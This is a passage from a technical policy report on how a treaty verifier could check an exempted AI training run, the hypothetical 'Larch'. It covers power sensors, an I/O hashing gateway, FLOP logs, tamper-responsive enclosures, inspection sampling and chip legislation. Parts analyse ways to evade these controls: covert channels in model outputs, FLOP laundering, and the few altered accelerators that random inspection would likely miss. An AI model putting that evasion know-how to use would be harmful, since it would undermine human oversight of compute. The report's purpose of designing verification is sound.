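One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, though. It came while the GPU was idle, which was 8.35 of the 8.8 hours. The GPU spent less than half an hour answering queries, with no false alarms. Statistically, a test this short is compatible with as many as 6.3 false alarms an hour during queries, or 63,000 an hour on 10,000 GPUs. The real rate could also be far lower, and Kimpson did not measure the rate for permitted training.

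The verifier could investigate fewer false alarms by ignoring isolated ones. Suppose each accelerator spends 0.1 per cent of its time in a false alarm, independently of the others, and the verifier investigates only when at least four of a server's eight accelerators are in alarm together. There are 70 ways to choose four accelerators from eight, so the chance of this on a given server at any moment is about 70 × 0.001^4, or 7 × 10^-11. Across Larch's 512 servers, such alarms would total about a tenth of a second over the whole run.

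In practice, false alarms would not be independent, because Larch's accelerators work in step. If saving a checkpoint looked unusual on one, it would probably look unusual on all 4,096. The rule would also miss hidden work that used fewer than four accelerators in each server.

A facility meter avoids this problem because it produces only one stream of alarms. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* reports three false alarms. However, a small job can go unnoticed in the facility's total power use. The simulated facility always ran eight small training and fine-tuning jobs in the background, which together used a tenth of its peak power, and the researchers set the alarm threshold with those jobs present. A tenth of Larch's accelerators, running at 40 per cent of top speed, could perform 10^22 FLOP in about 17 hours.

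Sensors are therefore more useful for deciding where to look than for proving a violation. An alarm could trigger a memory snapshot of the kind Shavit proposed, and inspectors would then investigate only the snapshots that did not fit Larch's transcript.

### Hashing everything that crosses the boundary

If hidden work escapes detection, the verifier may still be able to stop the operator from taking the result out of the data centre. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway that hashes all the traffic entering or leaving:

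1. Every data connection between the cluster and the outside world passes through the gateway.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each message's header that a sender could use to hide information. It also releases messages on a fixed schedule, so their timing carries very little information.
3. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator stores the contents.
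4. The verifier later selects hashes at random. The operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which checks whether the declared work explains it.

If the operator has misreported 0.1 per cent of the records, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

Rival states could use this system without agreeing on a processor that both trust. The verifier can supply the chip that computes the hashes, because the operator can check what it sends. A passive optical splitter, which divides the light in a fibre, gives the operator a copy of everything the chip sends to the verifier. The operator can then recompute the hashes and confirm that no other information is leaving. The verifier uses a splitter in the same way to check that the operator's equipment has not altered the hashes.

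Some header values have to be random for security reasons, and whoever chose them could use them to send a secret message. The operator and the verifier therefore choose them together, in a way that neither can control. Each picks a number and sends the other a hash of it, which commits them both before either number is known. They then reveal the numbers and combine them with XOR, which gives 1 wherever the digits differ and 0 wherever they match. If the operator picked 1011 and the verifier picked 0110, the result is 1101.

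This arrangement avoids the difficulty of proving that a factory built a guarantee processor honestly. But the gateway can monitor only the traffic at the boundary, while a guarantee processor could inspect the work itself.

Cankaya and colleagues designed the gateway for data centres that answer customers' queries, but it has a significant leak there. Language models' answers vary slightly because of rounding, and an operator could hide about 0.1 bits of information per token in these variations. With 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second, this comes to 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

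The gateway would work better for an exempted run because Larch has no customers during training. Its Predictor takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If the verifier limited outgoing traffic to 1 gigabyte a day, the operator would need 200 days to move an undeclared model of that size out of the cluster.

Instead of sending the model out, the operator could leave it on a disk in the data centre until the monitoring ended on 14 February, so the verifier would have to account for all the storage before lifting the restrictions. The scheme also fails if data can leave the building any other way. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the gateway, but expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

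### Counting the computation behind a model

A hash identifies the data that left the building but not how much computation went into it. The flexHEG method of counting FLOP, in which the interlock attaches a log of sources to every message, could supply that figure. The flexHEG report *Part II: Technical Options* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains why a single running total would not be enough.

Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to accelerator B. B performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each message carried only a single total, B would report 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000.

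Separate counts for each accelerator avoid this error:

| Event | A's log | B's log |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 0 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |

When the last message arrives, A already has an entry for itself and doesn't add it again, so the log correctly totals 3,000.

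Before the run, the operator switches off every accelerator long enough to clear its memory, so no uncounted results remain from earlier work. Each accelerator then starts with a new identity number and a count of zero. A long message can cause a small error in the count, because the accelerator may perform more operations after sending the log but before it finishes sending the data. The log therefore includes an allowance for these operations, and the interlock stops the message if the accelerator exceeds that allowance.

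Anything that leaves the cluster can carry a signed certificate with the complete log. If someone later combines two files from the same run, the certificates show which accelerators contributed to both, so their work counts only once.

The certificate for Larch's released checkpoint should show no more than 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP. It would expose an operator who trained the model for longer than declared, but not one who ran an unrelated agent on the same cluster, because the agent's computation didn't influence the checkpoint. To find that work, the verifier should also add up the local counters of all 4,096 accelerators. If the total were 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, the operator would have to explain the other 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

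Part of the gap could have an innocent explanation, such as steps lost in a hardware failure. Petrie and Aarne point out that the log may also omit work on messages that an accelerator never sends, such as failed attempts to generate synthetic reasoning. Larch's Explainer could produce many such failed attempts, so the declaration should include an estimate of how much work will be discarded.

### Auditing or delaying data from outside

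An operator could defeat the count by doing some of the work on another cluster and importing the results as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP "laundering". To prevent it, the log has a separate entry for each piece of outside data, with its size and hash. The data then needs either an audit or a delay.

The audit would work like the one for Larch's dataset. The verifier would compare the hash the auditor certified with the one in the log. If another monitored cluster produced some of the data, the operator could submit that cluster's certificate too, and the verifier could add its FLOP to the total.

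A delay needs less inspection. The operator only has to show that the hash existed some time before the run, for example by having an auditor record it or by publishing it on a public blockchain. Petrie and Aarne calculate that if a treaty limited each run to 10^26 FLOP and set a delay of three months, an operator would need ten restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10^27 FLOP by chaining runs together. Clusters running at the same time would have to exchange data constantly to train one model, so a delay of a few seconds might be enough. The interlock could hold the data for that long.

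A three-month rule would have required Larch's operator to register the dataset hash, c3d8…, by 11 October 2026. That would have kept out any answers that an agent wrote in December. But an operator who planned ahead could have generated the answers in September, so the rule doesn't replace the audit.

Petrie and Aarne would let small amounts of unexplained data enter without a long delay, as long as the log keeps a running total. This is reasonable for a limit on computation, but it could undermine the exemption, because a reward takes very little space. Larch trains on 2 trillion tokens of explanations, which is 4 billion explanations if each is 500 tokens long. A one-bit verdict on each, good or bad, would take only 500 megabytes, or about 165 bytes a second over 35 days.

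Larch's declaration therefore permits no outside data during the run. The operator still has to send some instructions, such as a command to restart after a hardware failure, but the verifier could limit these to a short list and log each one. If the list had 16 commands and the operator sent nine a day, those choices could convey only 1,260 bits during the run, far fewer than the 4 billion the operator would need to judge every explanation.

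## Guarding against physical tampering, including by a state

Most of the checks described so far rely on hardware in the operator's building. Larch's operator might have months alone with the 4,096 accelerators before the run starts. If the operator could open one without anyone noticing, it might copy the signing key, reset a FLOP counter or disconnect the guarantee processor. The enclave attacks of 2025 showed that physical access is enough to extract keys from some current products.

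O'Gara and colleagues define several degrees of protection. A tamper-resistant device makes an attack too expensive for some attackers, but not all. A tamper-evident device lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that an attack has happened, but does not stop it. A tamper-responsive device reacts to the attack, for example by deleting its keys. A tamper-proof device would defeat every relevant attacker, but nobody has yet built one for AI accelerators. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts what the field needs most. A tamper-proof module for protecting AI models ranked eighth in importance.

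### Seals, meshes and self-disabling enclosures

The cheapest protection is to seal each server and point cameras at it. The seal breaks or visibly changes when somebody opens the case, and an inspector checks it on the next visit. Petrie and Aarne think this would be fairly simple to adapt, because nuclear inspectors already use seals and cameras, and data centres usually have cameras. However, people can apparently defeat some of the seals used in the Cold War. An operator might do this on a few servers, but doing it across a large part of a data centre would be much harder. The verifier would also need its own cameras, since the operator could edit the recordings from any others.

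A conductive mesh can detect an intrusion as it happens. Engineers embed a thin electrical track in the wall of the enclosure, winding it back and forth to cover the surface. A circuit inside keeps measuring the track's electrical properties, which change if someone cuts or drills through the wall. Designers can add sensors for temperature, radiation and abnormal voltage. Another method sends radio waves around the enclosure and detects changes in how they reflect, although tests of one prototype used only metal probes. Petrie and Aarne suggest spreading the sensors out and letting each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker cannot succeed by disabling a single part.

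Sensors need power, so an attacker could wait until the device has none. A battery solves this in the data centre, but the accelerator also needs protection on its way there from the factory. O'Gara and colleagues suggest supplying power throughout the journey, as hauliers do for refrigerated goods.

An enclosure can also protect a key while the power is off. No two meshes are exactly alike, so a device can measure its own mesh when it starts up and calculate a key from the measurements. The mesh acts as a physically unclonable function, like those that identify individual chips, but covers the whole enclosure. Drilling through the wall changes the measurements, so the device can no longer recreate the key and cannot sign reports or decrypt its data. Calculating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. O'Gara and colleagues therefore describe a device that calculates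 its key first and then uses the same circuit to watch for intruders.

An accelerator that loses its key can no longer sign reports, but it may still run. The manufacturer could encrypt the firmware so that the accelerator needs the key to run. Petrie and Aarne doubt that this would stop a state, because a state that obtained the decrypted firmware once could restart all its accelerators. A single employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

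The enclosure has to permanently disable the accelerator if the owner breaks in. One way is to charge capacitors during normal operation and release a damaging voltage into the chip when the sensors detect an attack. Engineers could add the capacitors to existing accelerators. A new chip could instead contain thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny gaps in the circuit that a high voltage permanently closes. The chip would work only with the right pattern of open and closed antifuses, so closing many of them at once would ruin it. A more experimental idea is to coat the chip with nanothermite, a reactive material that burns hot enough to destroy it.

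A destructive response makes false alarms expensive. If each of Larch's accelerators had a false alarm once a century on average, the operator would lose about four of them in 35 days. Deleting only the keys would do less damage, because an inspector could examine the accelerator and install new keys. Petrie and Aarne also propose that each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal, so that the verifier could investigate any that stopped sending it.

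### What FIPS 140 level 4 certifies

Tamper-responsive enclosures already protect cryptographic modules, the small devices in which banks and other organisations keep their most important keys. The US government standard FIPS 140 grades these modules at four levels. The highest, Level 4, requires an enclosure that protects the module from every direction and is very likely to detect any attempt to break in. When an attempt is detected, the module must immediately delete its unencrypted keys. The module also needs protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages.

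According to Petrie and Aarne, only four devices had this rating in April 2025, all sold by IBM or Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although an older IBM device had been broken. This record offers limited reassurance because the makers publish little about their defences. Such secrecy is common in hardware security, but a rival state would be reluctant to rely on a design it could not inspect.

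The certificate also covers less than an exempted run needs. It applies to a device that protects keys, and deleting keys does not by itself stop an accelerator from training. Gekker and colleagues add that the current standard, FIPS 140-3, does not explicitly include states among the attackers it is meant to stop.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest extending the top two levels to suit high-performance chips and to cover side channels, which are unintended signals, such as radio emissions, that can reveal what a device is doing. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) already requires shielded racks for the models it covers, with enough shielding to weaken escaping signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power. This makes it much harder to eavesdrop from outside, but it would not stop an operator from opening the rack.

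### Heat, repairs and the size of the enclosure

Sealing an enclosure against attackers also blocks cooling air, and AI chips produce a lot of heat. Nvidia's B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater, so a rack of 72 could produce about 86 kilowatts. O'Gara and colleagues point out that much of the research on hardware security concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, so engineers may have to do substantial work to adapt it.

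Designers could put the protective layer between the chip and its cooling plate, but the layer would have to be very thin and conduct heat very well. Otherwise, the enclosure would have to surround the cooling plate too, and the heat would have to pass through the enclosure's wall. With air cooling, the air could pass through a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path to the chip, while a radio sensor monitors the foam for tampering. With liquid cooling, the coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop outside, so that no pipe leads from the outside to the chip.

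The boundary could enclose anything from one chip to a whole building:

| Boundary | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | The protection can be in place early in manufacture, and breaking it would probably take advanced laboratory equipment | It needs close integration with the chip, and ideally encryption for all data that leaves it |
| Rack | Racks have standard dimensions, so engineers could design an enclosure sooner | One successful break-in exposes many accelerators |
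| Building | The accelerators need no changes | Staff have to enter, so guards and inspectors must watch them |

Petrie and Aarne favour combining boundaries, because a rack enclosure would make it harder to bring tools close to a protected chip.

Repairs are a bigger problem for large enclosures, which the operator should ideally never open. Suppose each accelerator has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year. A rack of 72 then has about a 52 per cent chance of at least one failure. Installing two spare accelerators would reduce the chance of having fewer than 72 working accelerators to about 4 per cent. Spares work best in Nvidia's racks, where central switches connect the accelerators. Google connects its TPUs in a grid, so a single failure also disrupts the routes between other chips.

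The operator could use a repair as cover for tampering. During Meta's training of Llama 3, confirmed hardware problems caused 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions. If interruptions occurred at the same rate per accelerator, Larch would have about 77 in 35 days. Inspectors could attend each repair that required opening an enclosure, or the operator could replace the sealed unit and leave the faulty one for them to examine.

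### Secret and open violations

The protection an exempted run needs depends on whether the operator cares about being caught. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish a covertly adversarial setting, in which attackers will spend substantial resources but want to avoid discovery, from an openly adversarial one, in which they do not care whether they are discovered. The covert setting includes a company that would lose its licence if caught and a state that wants its rivals to keep obeying a treaty.

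Tamper evidence can be enough against such an operator, because a broken seal could lead to the penalty it wants to avoid. But if a state expelled the inspectors on 20 January and opened all of Larch's accelerators, the verifier would learn nothing new from the broken seals. The enclosures would have to disable the accelerators to limit what the state could do next. Petrie and Aarne therefore accept tamper evidence for verifying past work, but require a tamper response for guarantees about future use. For example, if Larch's operator locked its accelerators to the declared program until 14 February, tamper evidence would not stop it from breaking in and removing the lock.

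Even an imperfect tamper response could slow an open violation. Suppose a state has 20 teams, each team can open one accelerator a day, and half of the attempts destroy the chip. The teams would need about 205 days to open every accelerator in Larch's cluster and would be left with 2,048 that work. With half of Larch's accelerators, a run of the same size would then take about 70 days instead of 35, so other governments would have most of a year to respond. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) similarly aims for its licensing circuits to prevent a state that openly tries to unlock chips from using 10,000 or more of them without authorisation.

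An operator might also tamper with its accelerators in secret, train an agent, and then violate the rules openly once the agent gives it an advantage and it no longer cares about inspections. Tamper evidence deters this only if inspectors are likely to arrive before that point, so the interval between inspections should be shorter than a forbidden training run.

### How many accelerators an operator would have to alter

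Suppose that an operator owns 100,000 accelerators and that inspectors examine 300, which the verifier has chosen at random. If the operator has altered 1,000, the formula used earlier for sampling training steps gives a chance of finding at least one of:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

If the operator has altered only ten, the chance is:

1 − 0.9999^300 ≈ 3%

The usefulness of the inspection therefore depends on how many altered accelerators a forbidden run needs. The table assumes H100s working at 40 per cent of their top speed:

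| Forbidden activity | Duration | Altered accelerators | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing a model or signing key | Not applicable | 1 | 0.3% |
| Training with 10^22 FLOP | 29 days | 10 | 3% |
| Training with 10^24 FLOP | 1 year | 80 | 21% |
| Training with 10^24 FLOP | 29 days | 1,000 | 95% |
| Training with 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 29 days | 4,000 | Over 99.99% |

Random inspection works well against large runs. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 accelerators over 56 days. If an operator altered that many accelerators out of 100,000, the inspectors would have a 99.8 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

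Inspecting a sample of accelerators works badly against the conversion of a finished predictor into an agent, which earlier examples assumed would take 10^22 FLOP. Ten altered accelerators could do this within Larch's 35 days. Inspectors would have to examine about 26,000 of the 100,000 accelerators to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten. Twelve monthly inspections of 300 accelerators each would have about a 30 per cent chance of finding one if the operator could not repair the seals, but by then the agent would probably exist.

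These figures also assume that inspectors recognise every altered accelerator they examine. If they recognised only half, the chance of finding at least one of the 1,000 would fall from 95 to 78 per cent. Petrie and Aarne warn that a company might report a small number of altered devices as lost. The verifier should therefore treat a missing accelerator as a failed inspection unless the operator can account for it.

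Larger enclosures would improve the odds of catching a small violation. In racks of 72, the 100,000 accelerators would fill about 1,389 racks. An operator who wanted ten accelerators would have to open only one rack. Inspecting 300 racks would have a 22 per cent chance of finding it, compared with a 3 per cent chance of finding any of the ten by inspecting 300 accelerators enclosed individually. Each inspection would take longer, though, because a rack has far more surface to examine.

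### Companies, criminal groups and states

Ansari divides potential attackers into commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and states. Organised criminals are an example of the non-state groups. The table compares them, drawing partly on Petrie and Aarne's estimates of how many people each could involve:

| | Company | Criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Owns or rents the accelerators | Has to steal accelerators, bribe staff or work from a country with weak enforcement | Owns accelerators or can order companies to hand them over |
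| People and budget | A few trusted employees, because any of them could become a whistleblower | Commercially available equipment, used on selected devices | Hundreds of specialists in secret or thousands openly, with specialised laboratories |
| Reach into the supply chain | Little, unless it designs its own chips | Perhaps a stolen shipment | May be able to alter a design or influence a factory |

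A company would probably look for a software flaw before opening any hardware, since it could later claim that the flaw was an accident. Ansari thinks existing techniques, such as signed firmware and secure boot, could in principle deal with most attacks of this kind. But secrecy within a company can extend further than the table implies. Petrie and Aarne cite Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped modify cars to pass emissions tests. Google and Amazon also design their own accelerators, which gives them access to the supply chain that most companies lack.

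A criminal group is more likely to steal a finished predictor than to apply for an exemption. Compromising one device might be enough to steal it, and a broken seal would reveal the theft only after the group had copied the model. To prevent the theft, the enclosure would have to delete its keys as soon as it detected the attack.

Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a state to alter thousands of chips one at a time. Petrie and Aarne are less confident, because a state that found a reliable method could organise its staff to repeat it across many chips. All three recognise that altering a small number is feasible, which might be enough to convert an exempted predictor.

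Ansari considers a hidden change to a chip's design or manufacture the more serious threat from a state, because it would affect every chip in the production run. Inspectors would not find the flaw by comparing randomly selected chips with one another, since all of them would have it. They would have to compare the chips with a design they trusted.

### Trusting the chipmaker and the factory

A rival state has reason to distrust the chipmaker's signing keys even if nobody has stolen them. A government that could compel the chipmaker might use the keys to certify fake devices or sign altered firmware. A Chinese operator using American accelerators would instead fear that a signed update might spy on its work or shut it down.

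*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes revoking the designer's authority to sign updates. The chips could then accept only updates signed by several treaty members. Revocation is a standard feature of cryptographic systems, but it would not remove a backdoor that the designer had already installed. The parties would also need to generate new keys that the designer could not copy, perhaps by generating them inside each device while inspectors from both sides watched.

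A dishonest designer could also understate a chip's speed. If a cluster's accelerators could perform twice their published number of operations per second, a verifier relying on the published figure would miss half of the cluster's capacity. The verifier would need to test the chips' speed independently.

Joint oversight of manufacture would address some of these problems. Aarne and Petrie propose an international body that would check that factories produced and configured the devices correctly, and would keep a register of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres. Inspectors could confirm that the number of accelerators leaving a factory matched the number arriving at registered sites, and fit seals before any operator took delivery. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that basic serial numbers would not withstand deliberate fraud, so the register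 would need identifiers built into the hardware.

At present, inspectors would have few factories to watch. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory used in accelerators. However, factory inspections would not cover accelerators already in circulation. The paper cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

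To recognise a suspicious chip, inspectors at the factory could image its circuits and compare them with the design, as they would for the guarantee processor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests saving time by scanning only the security module or working on several parts in parallel. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the growing complexity of chips, which makes security features harder for attackers to find, also helps hide alterations from inspectors.

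The enclosure is especially difficult because engineers cannot prove physical defences correct, as they can with some software. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs design the enclosures for each other's accelerators, since each bloc would want the enclosure around the other's chips to be as strong as possible. This would not work for the guarantee processor, because a bloc could build in a hidden way to restrict the other's chips. Aarne and Petrie therefore think the blocs may need to design the enclosure together from the start, even if they can adapt existing designs for other components.

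### Better enclosures, inspections or a shutdown

Researchers disagree about how much a treaty should rely on these protections. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, but that the cost per device is hard to estimate. That cost matters a great deal to a state that violates the treaty openly. At $1,000 each, opening all of Larch's accelerators would cost about $4 million, which is trivial for a state. At $1 million each, it would cost about $4 billion, and the state might do better to build a secret cluster. Petrie and Aarne recommend developing a tamper-evident enclosure first. They suggest that governments with classified knowledge may be better placed to judge whether anyone can build an enclosure that would withstand an open attack by a state.

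Ansari argues for tamper evidence of the kind the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relies on, because absolute protection is unnecessary. The IAEA combines records of nuclear material with inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. An equivalent for AI would combine seals with a chip register and power monitoring, so a state would have to defeat several systems to hide tampering with its own accelerators.

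Ansari also acknowledges limits to the comparison. Radiation helps inspectors detect nuclear material at borders, but accelerators give off no such signal. The IAEA works with the consent of its members and cannot shut down their facilities. A state can also copy a trained model freely, so finding the altered accelerators would not recover the agent they had trained. The standard is therefore more convincing for a limit on very large runs than for an exemption that a few altered accelerators could undermine.

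Scher and colleagues' draft agreement provides for continuous on-site verification using inspectors and tamper-proof cameras, so verification would not have to wait for better enclosures. Where this cannot provide enough assurance, the operator must switch the accelerators off and inspectors must keep confirming that they are off. Remote monitoring could take over once the technology matures, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates would take one to five years for tamper-proof chips. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite the 23,000 seals that inspectors use at nuclear facilities.

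Other proposals rely on people in a similar way. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight and found that seven include on-site inspectors, while only four include on-chip verification mechanisms. They consider a complete shutdown reliable as a last resort, because an operator can cut power to a whole facility from one point.

For a run like Larch, this is the strongest protection available now. Inspectors could stay at one site for 35 days, watch every repair and leave only after accounting for the accelerators and storage. A state might find that too intrusive for its most sensitive data centres. The inspectors would also still depend on the state's cooperation. If it expelled them in the third week, they could no longer confirm that the power was off, and the accelerators would keep working unless their enclosures could disable them.

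## Choosing between firmware, added hardware and new chips

Inspectors would have to stay at Larch's site because its H100s have neither a guarantee processor nor an enclosure that can disable them. How soon hardware could replace some of the inspectors' work depends on how engineers add it to the accelerators. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes four ways to do this. Developers could write software that uses the chips' existing security features, chipmakers could issue new firmware, other companies could fit extra devices, or chipmakers could redesign the accelerators.

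| Route | Earliest use in an exempted run | Security against the operator | Main cost | Dependence on the chipmaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software in existing enclaves | Now, for single servers and some racks | Fails if the operator extracts the keys | Some lost speed | High, because the chipmaker certifies the keys |
| New firmware | Soon after the chipmaker agrees | Stops altered software but not every physical attack | Engineering time | Complete, because only the chipmaker can sign it |
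| Added devices | About 1 to 4 years | Good if an enclosure keeps the device attached | A device for each server or accelerator | Lower, but the chipmaker may have to allow access to memory |
| Redesigned chips | About 1 to 4 years for the first ones | Potentially the best | Changes to every leading design | Complete |

### What each route would add

Only software is ready for a run that starts in January 2027. Aarne's *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* describes today's signed reports and enclaves as a patchwork and proposes extending them to a whole data centre. Outsiders would also have access to tamper-evident cameras and could check who had entered the building. The proposal needs further research and, just as importantly, precise standards. A regulator cannot require a "verifiable data centre", and two states cannot agree to build them, until somebody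 defines the term.

New firmware could make accelerators run only with a valid licence, which the regulator would renew only after receiving satisfactory evidence about their recent work. If Larch's evidence stopped arriving in the third week, its accelerators would stop when the current licence expired, without anyone having to enter the building. This could work without new hardware, but the verifier would depend on the company that signed the firmware.

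Added devices reduce this dependence because another company, or a group of states, could make them. A device could replace the network card or plug into a spare socket. For example, each tray of servers in Nvidia's NVL72 rack has eight slots for storage drives, some of which may be empty. Added devices are also the only hardware option for accelerators that are already installed. That could matter a lot in a treaty with China, whose operators may be unable to buy new American chips.

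The main weakness of an added device is that the operator may be able to detach it. Somebody could also divert accelerators before the device is fitted. Redesigned chips avoid the second problem because the factory would print the guarantee processor and the accelerator from the same mask, the pattern that defines a chip's circuits, so every copy of the chip would include the processor.

The early flexHEG proof of concept, at less than $5,000 a unit, gives a rough idea of what a device might cost. Assuming an H100 costs $30,000, one such device per accelerator would raise the cost of the chips by up to 17 per cent, well above the 5 per cent that *Technical Options* guesses developers would tolerate under regulation. One device for each server of eight accelerators would add only about 2 per cent, or $2.6 million for all 512 of Larch's servers. A secure enclosure would cost extra.

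### How long new chips would take to replace old ones

For redesigned chips, *Technical Options* adds together two periods. It roughly estimates that chipmakers would need 1 to 4 years to change all the leading accelerator designs. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, a figure based on work by the research institute Epoch AI:

shortest: 1 + 2.7 = 3.7 years

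longest: 4 + 3.9 = 7.9 years

If chipmakers started in December 2026, the changeover would end between August 2030 and late 2034.

Aarne and two colleagues reached a similar figure in 2024. Ansari cites their estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip controls, followed by 4 years for the controls to become sufficiently widespread. Estimates for less ambitious steps are shorter:

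| Step | Years | Completion after a December 2026 start |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosures | 1 to 3 | December 2027 to December 2029 |
| Guarantee hardware that is easy to integrate | 2 to 4 | December 2028 to December 2030 |
| Redesigned chips displace older ones at the frontier | 3.7 to 7.9 | August 2030 to late 2034 |
| On-chip controls become widespread (Aarne and colleagues) | 5.5 to 8 | Mid-2032 to December 2034 |

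The lower end of the flexHEG estimate looks optimistic. *Technical Options* notes that Nvidia does not publish its design schedules, but that some sources say a major change takes three years from design to rollout. If that step takes three years, rather than one to four, the changeover would end between August 2032 and late 2033. The three years would also start only when a manufacturer begins active work, and no major chipmaker appears to have announced a project to build a guarantee processor.

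The replacement period depends on how fast the world's stock of chips grows. Suppose that the total computing power of installed chips doubles every year, that all new chips have the redesign and that no old ones wear out. After t years, the share of computing power without the redesign is:

1 / 2^t

The old chips' share would then fall to 15 per cent after 2.7 years and 7 per cent after 3.9. If growth slowed to 50 per cent a year, reaching those shares would take 4.6 and 6.7 years, and the whole changeover would take 5.6 to 10.7 years. *Technical Options* says growth could slow after 2030, because at the current rate AI chips would start to use a significant fraction of the world's electricity.

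Old chips also remain dangerous after frontier developers stop using them. Larch's H100s will still be able to train a model above the proposed treaty cap in about a month, however fast newer chips become. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier chips worldwide, and one per cent of them would be enough for 49 clusters of Larch's size. A regime for exempted runs therefore has to find or account for old chips long after 2034.

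But an exempted run does not have to wait for the full changeover to redesigned chips. Because the operator is asking for special permission, a regulator can require these chips as soon as the first ones go on sale, perhaps between 2027 and 2030. The requirement would also give chipmakers a reason to build them, if enough developers wanted the exemption. The longer estimates for the changeover matter mainly for detecting undeclared work.

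### The missed chance of deployment by 2027

*Technical Options* set a goal of large-scale deployment by 2027, because companies were planning to build huge data centres between 2025 and 2030. It warned that AI development after 2030 might still take place on the hardware installed in those centres. Every cluster that opens without guarantee hardware is one more that somebody must later refit, inspect or switch off.

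This goal almost certainly can't be met now. Ansari found no working prototype of on-chip metering in April 2026, and even a project that started today and took only a year would not deliver redesigned chips until the end of 2027. Enclaves, which now cover a whole Vera Rubin rack, have progressed much faster because customers will pay to keep their models and data private.

Money is probably a smaller obstacle than time. *Technical Options* puts the cost of developing a working flexHEG system at $10 million to $100 million, which is no more than a single training run can cost. A government could easily afford that, but designing new chips and replacing old ones would still take years.

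Ansari adds that delay could make the approach harder. A regulator can currently reach most of the world's accelerators through the few companies that can manufacture them. That window is narrowing, and developing and deploying the hardware would take about as long as the window lasts. If China built a large chip industry in the meantime, a redesign by Nvidia would cover a much smaller share of the world's accelerators.

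### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which aims to stop companies from smuggling AI chips to China, is the closest any American legislation has come to requiring verification hardware. It was not law as of 8 December 2026. That day, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which would require businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The House could vote on the bill within days.

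Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced the act in May 2025. Foster had originally planned a stronger measure, and told Reuters that regulators should also prevent chips from starting up without a proper export licence. This would have been a step towards the licensing firmware described above.

The Chip Security Act became weaker on its way through Congress. By the time the House Foreign Affairs Committee announced its approval in March, in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), the bill let exporters comply through inspections or written assurances instead of electronic tracking, if the Commerce Department allowed it. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the department would need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff, costing a total of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. That would pay for writing rules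 and processing licences, but would leave little for inspecting data centres.

In June, Huizenga (2026) offered a version for the defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. It would give the department one year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. It does not direct the department to require a kill switch, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, and it does not cover chips in the United States. These rules could help to confirm the location of Larch's accelerators if its cluster were in Malaysia, but not if it were in Texas.

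The most useful part for training verification might be a study, due within two years, in which the department would have to examine ways to prevent tampering and estimate the cost of defeating them on a large scale. That estimate would be close to the figure that Petrie and Aarne could not supply for secure enclosures, and it would help treaty negotiators decide how much to rely on such protections.

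Stronger mechanisms would come slowly, if at all. The department could require them up to two years after finishing the study, so Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, calculates that they might not arrive until about four years after the act passes. That would be around December 2030 if the bill is enacted in December 2026. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that the committee's version calls for "periodic" inspections instead of random ones, so an owner could move smuggled chips before the inspectors arrived. This criticism is sound and applies even more strongly to an operator hiding forbidden training, who might only need to switch to another program.

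Rehman also wants the act's optional record of each exported chip's location and user to be mandatory, because a later treaty could use it. A complete record would help the verifier of an exempted run ask what the operator's other accelerators were doing. Huizenga's June version keeps the record optional.

### Nvidia's location checks and its view of remote shutdown

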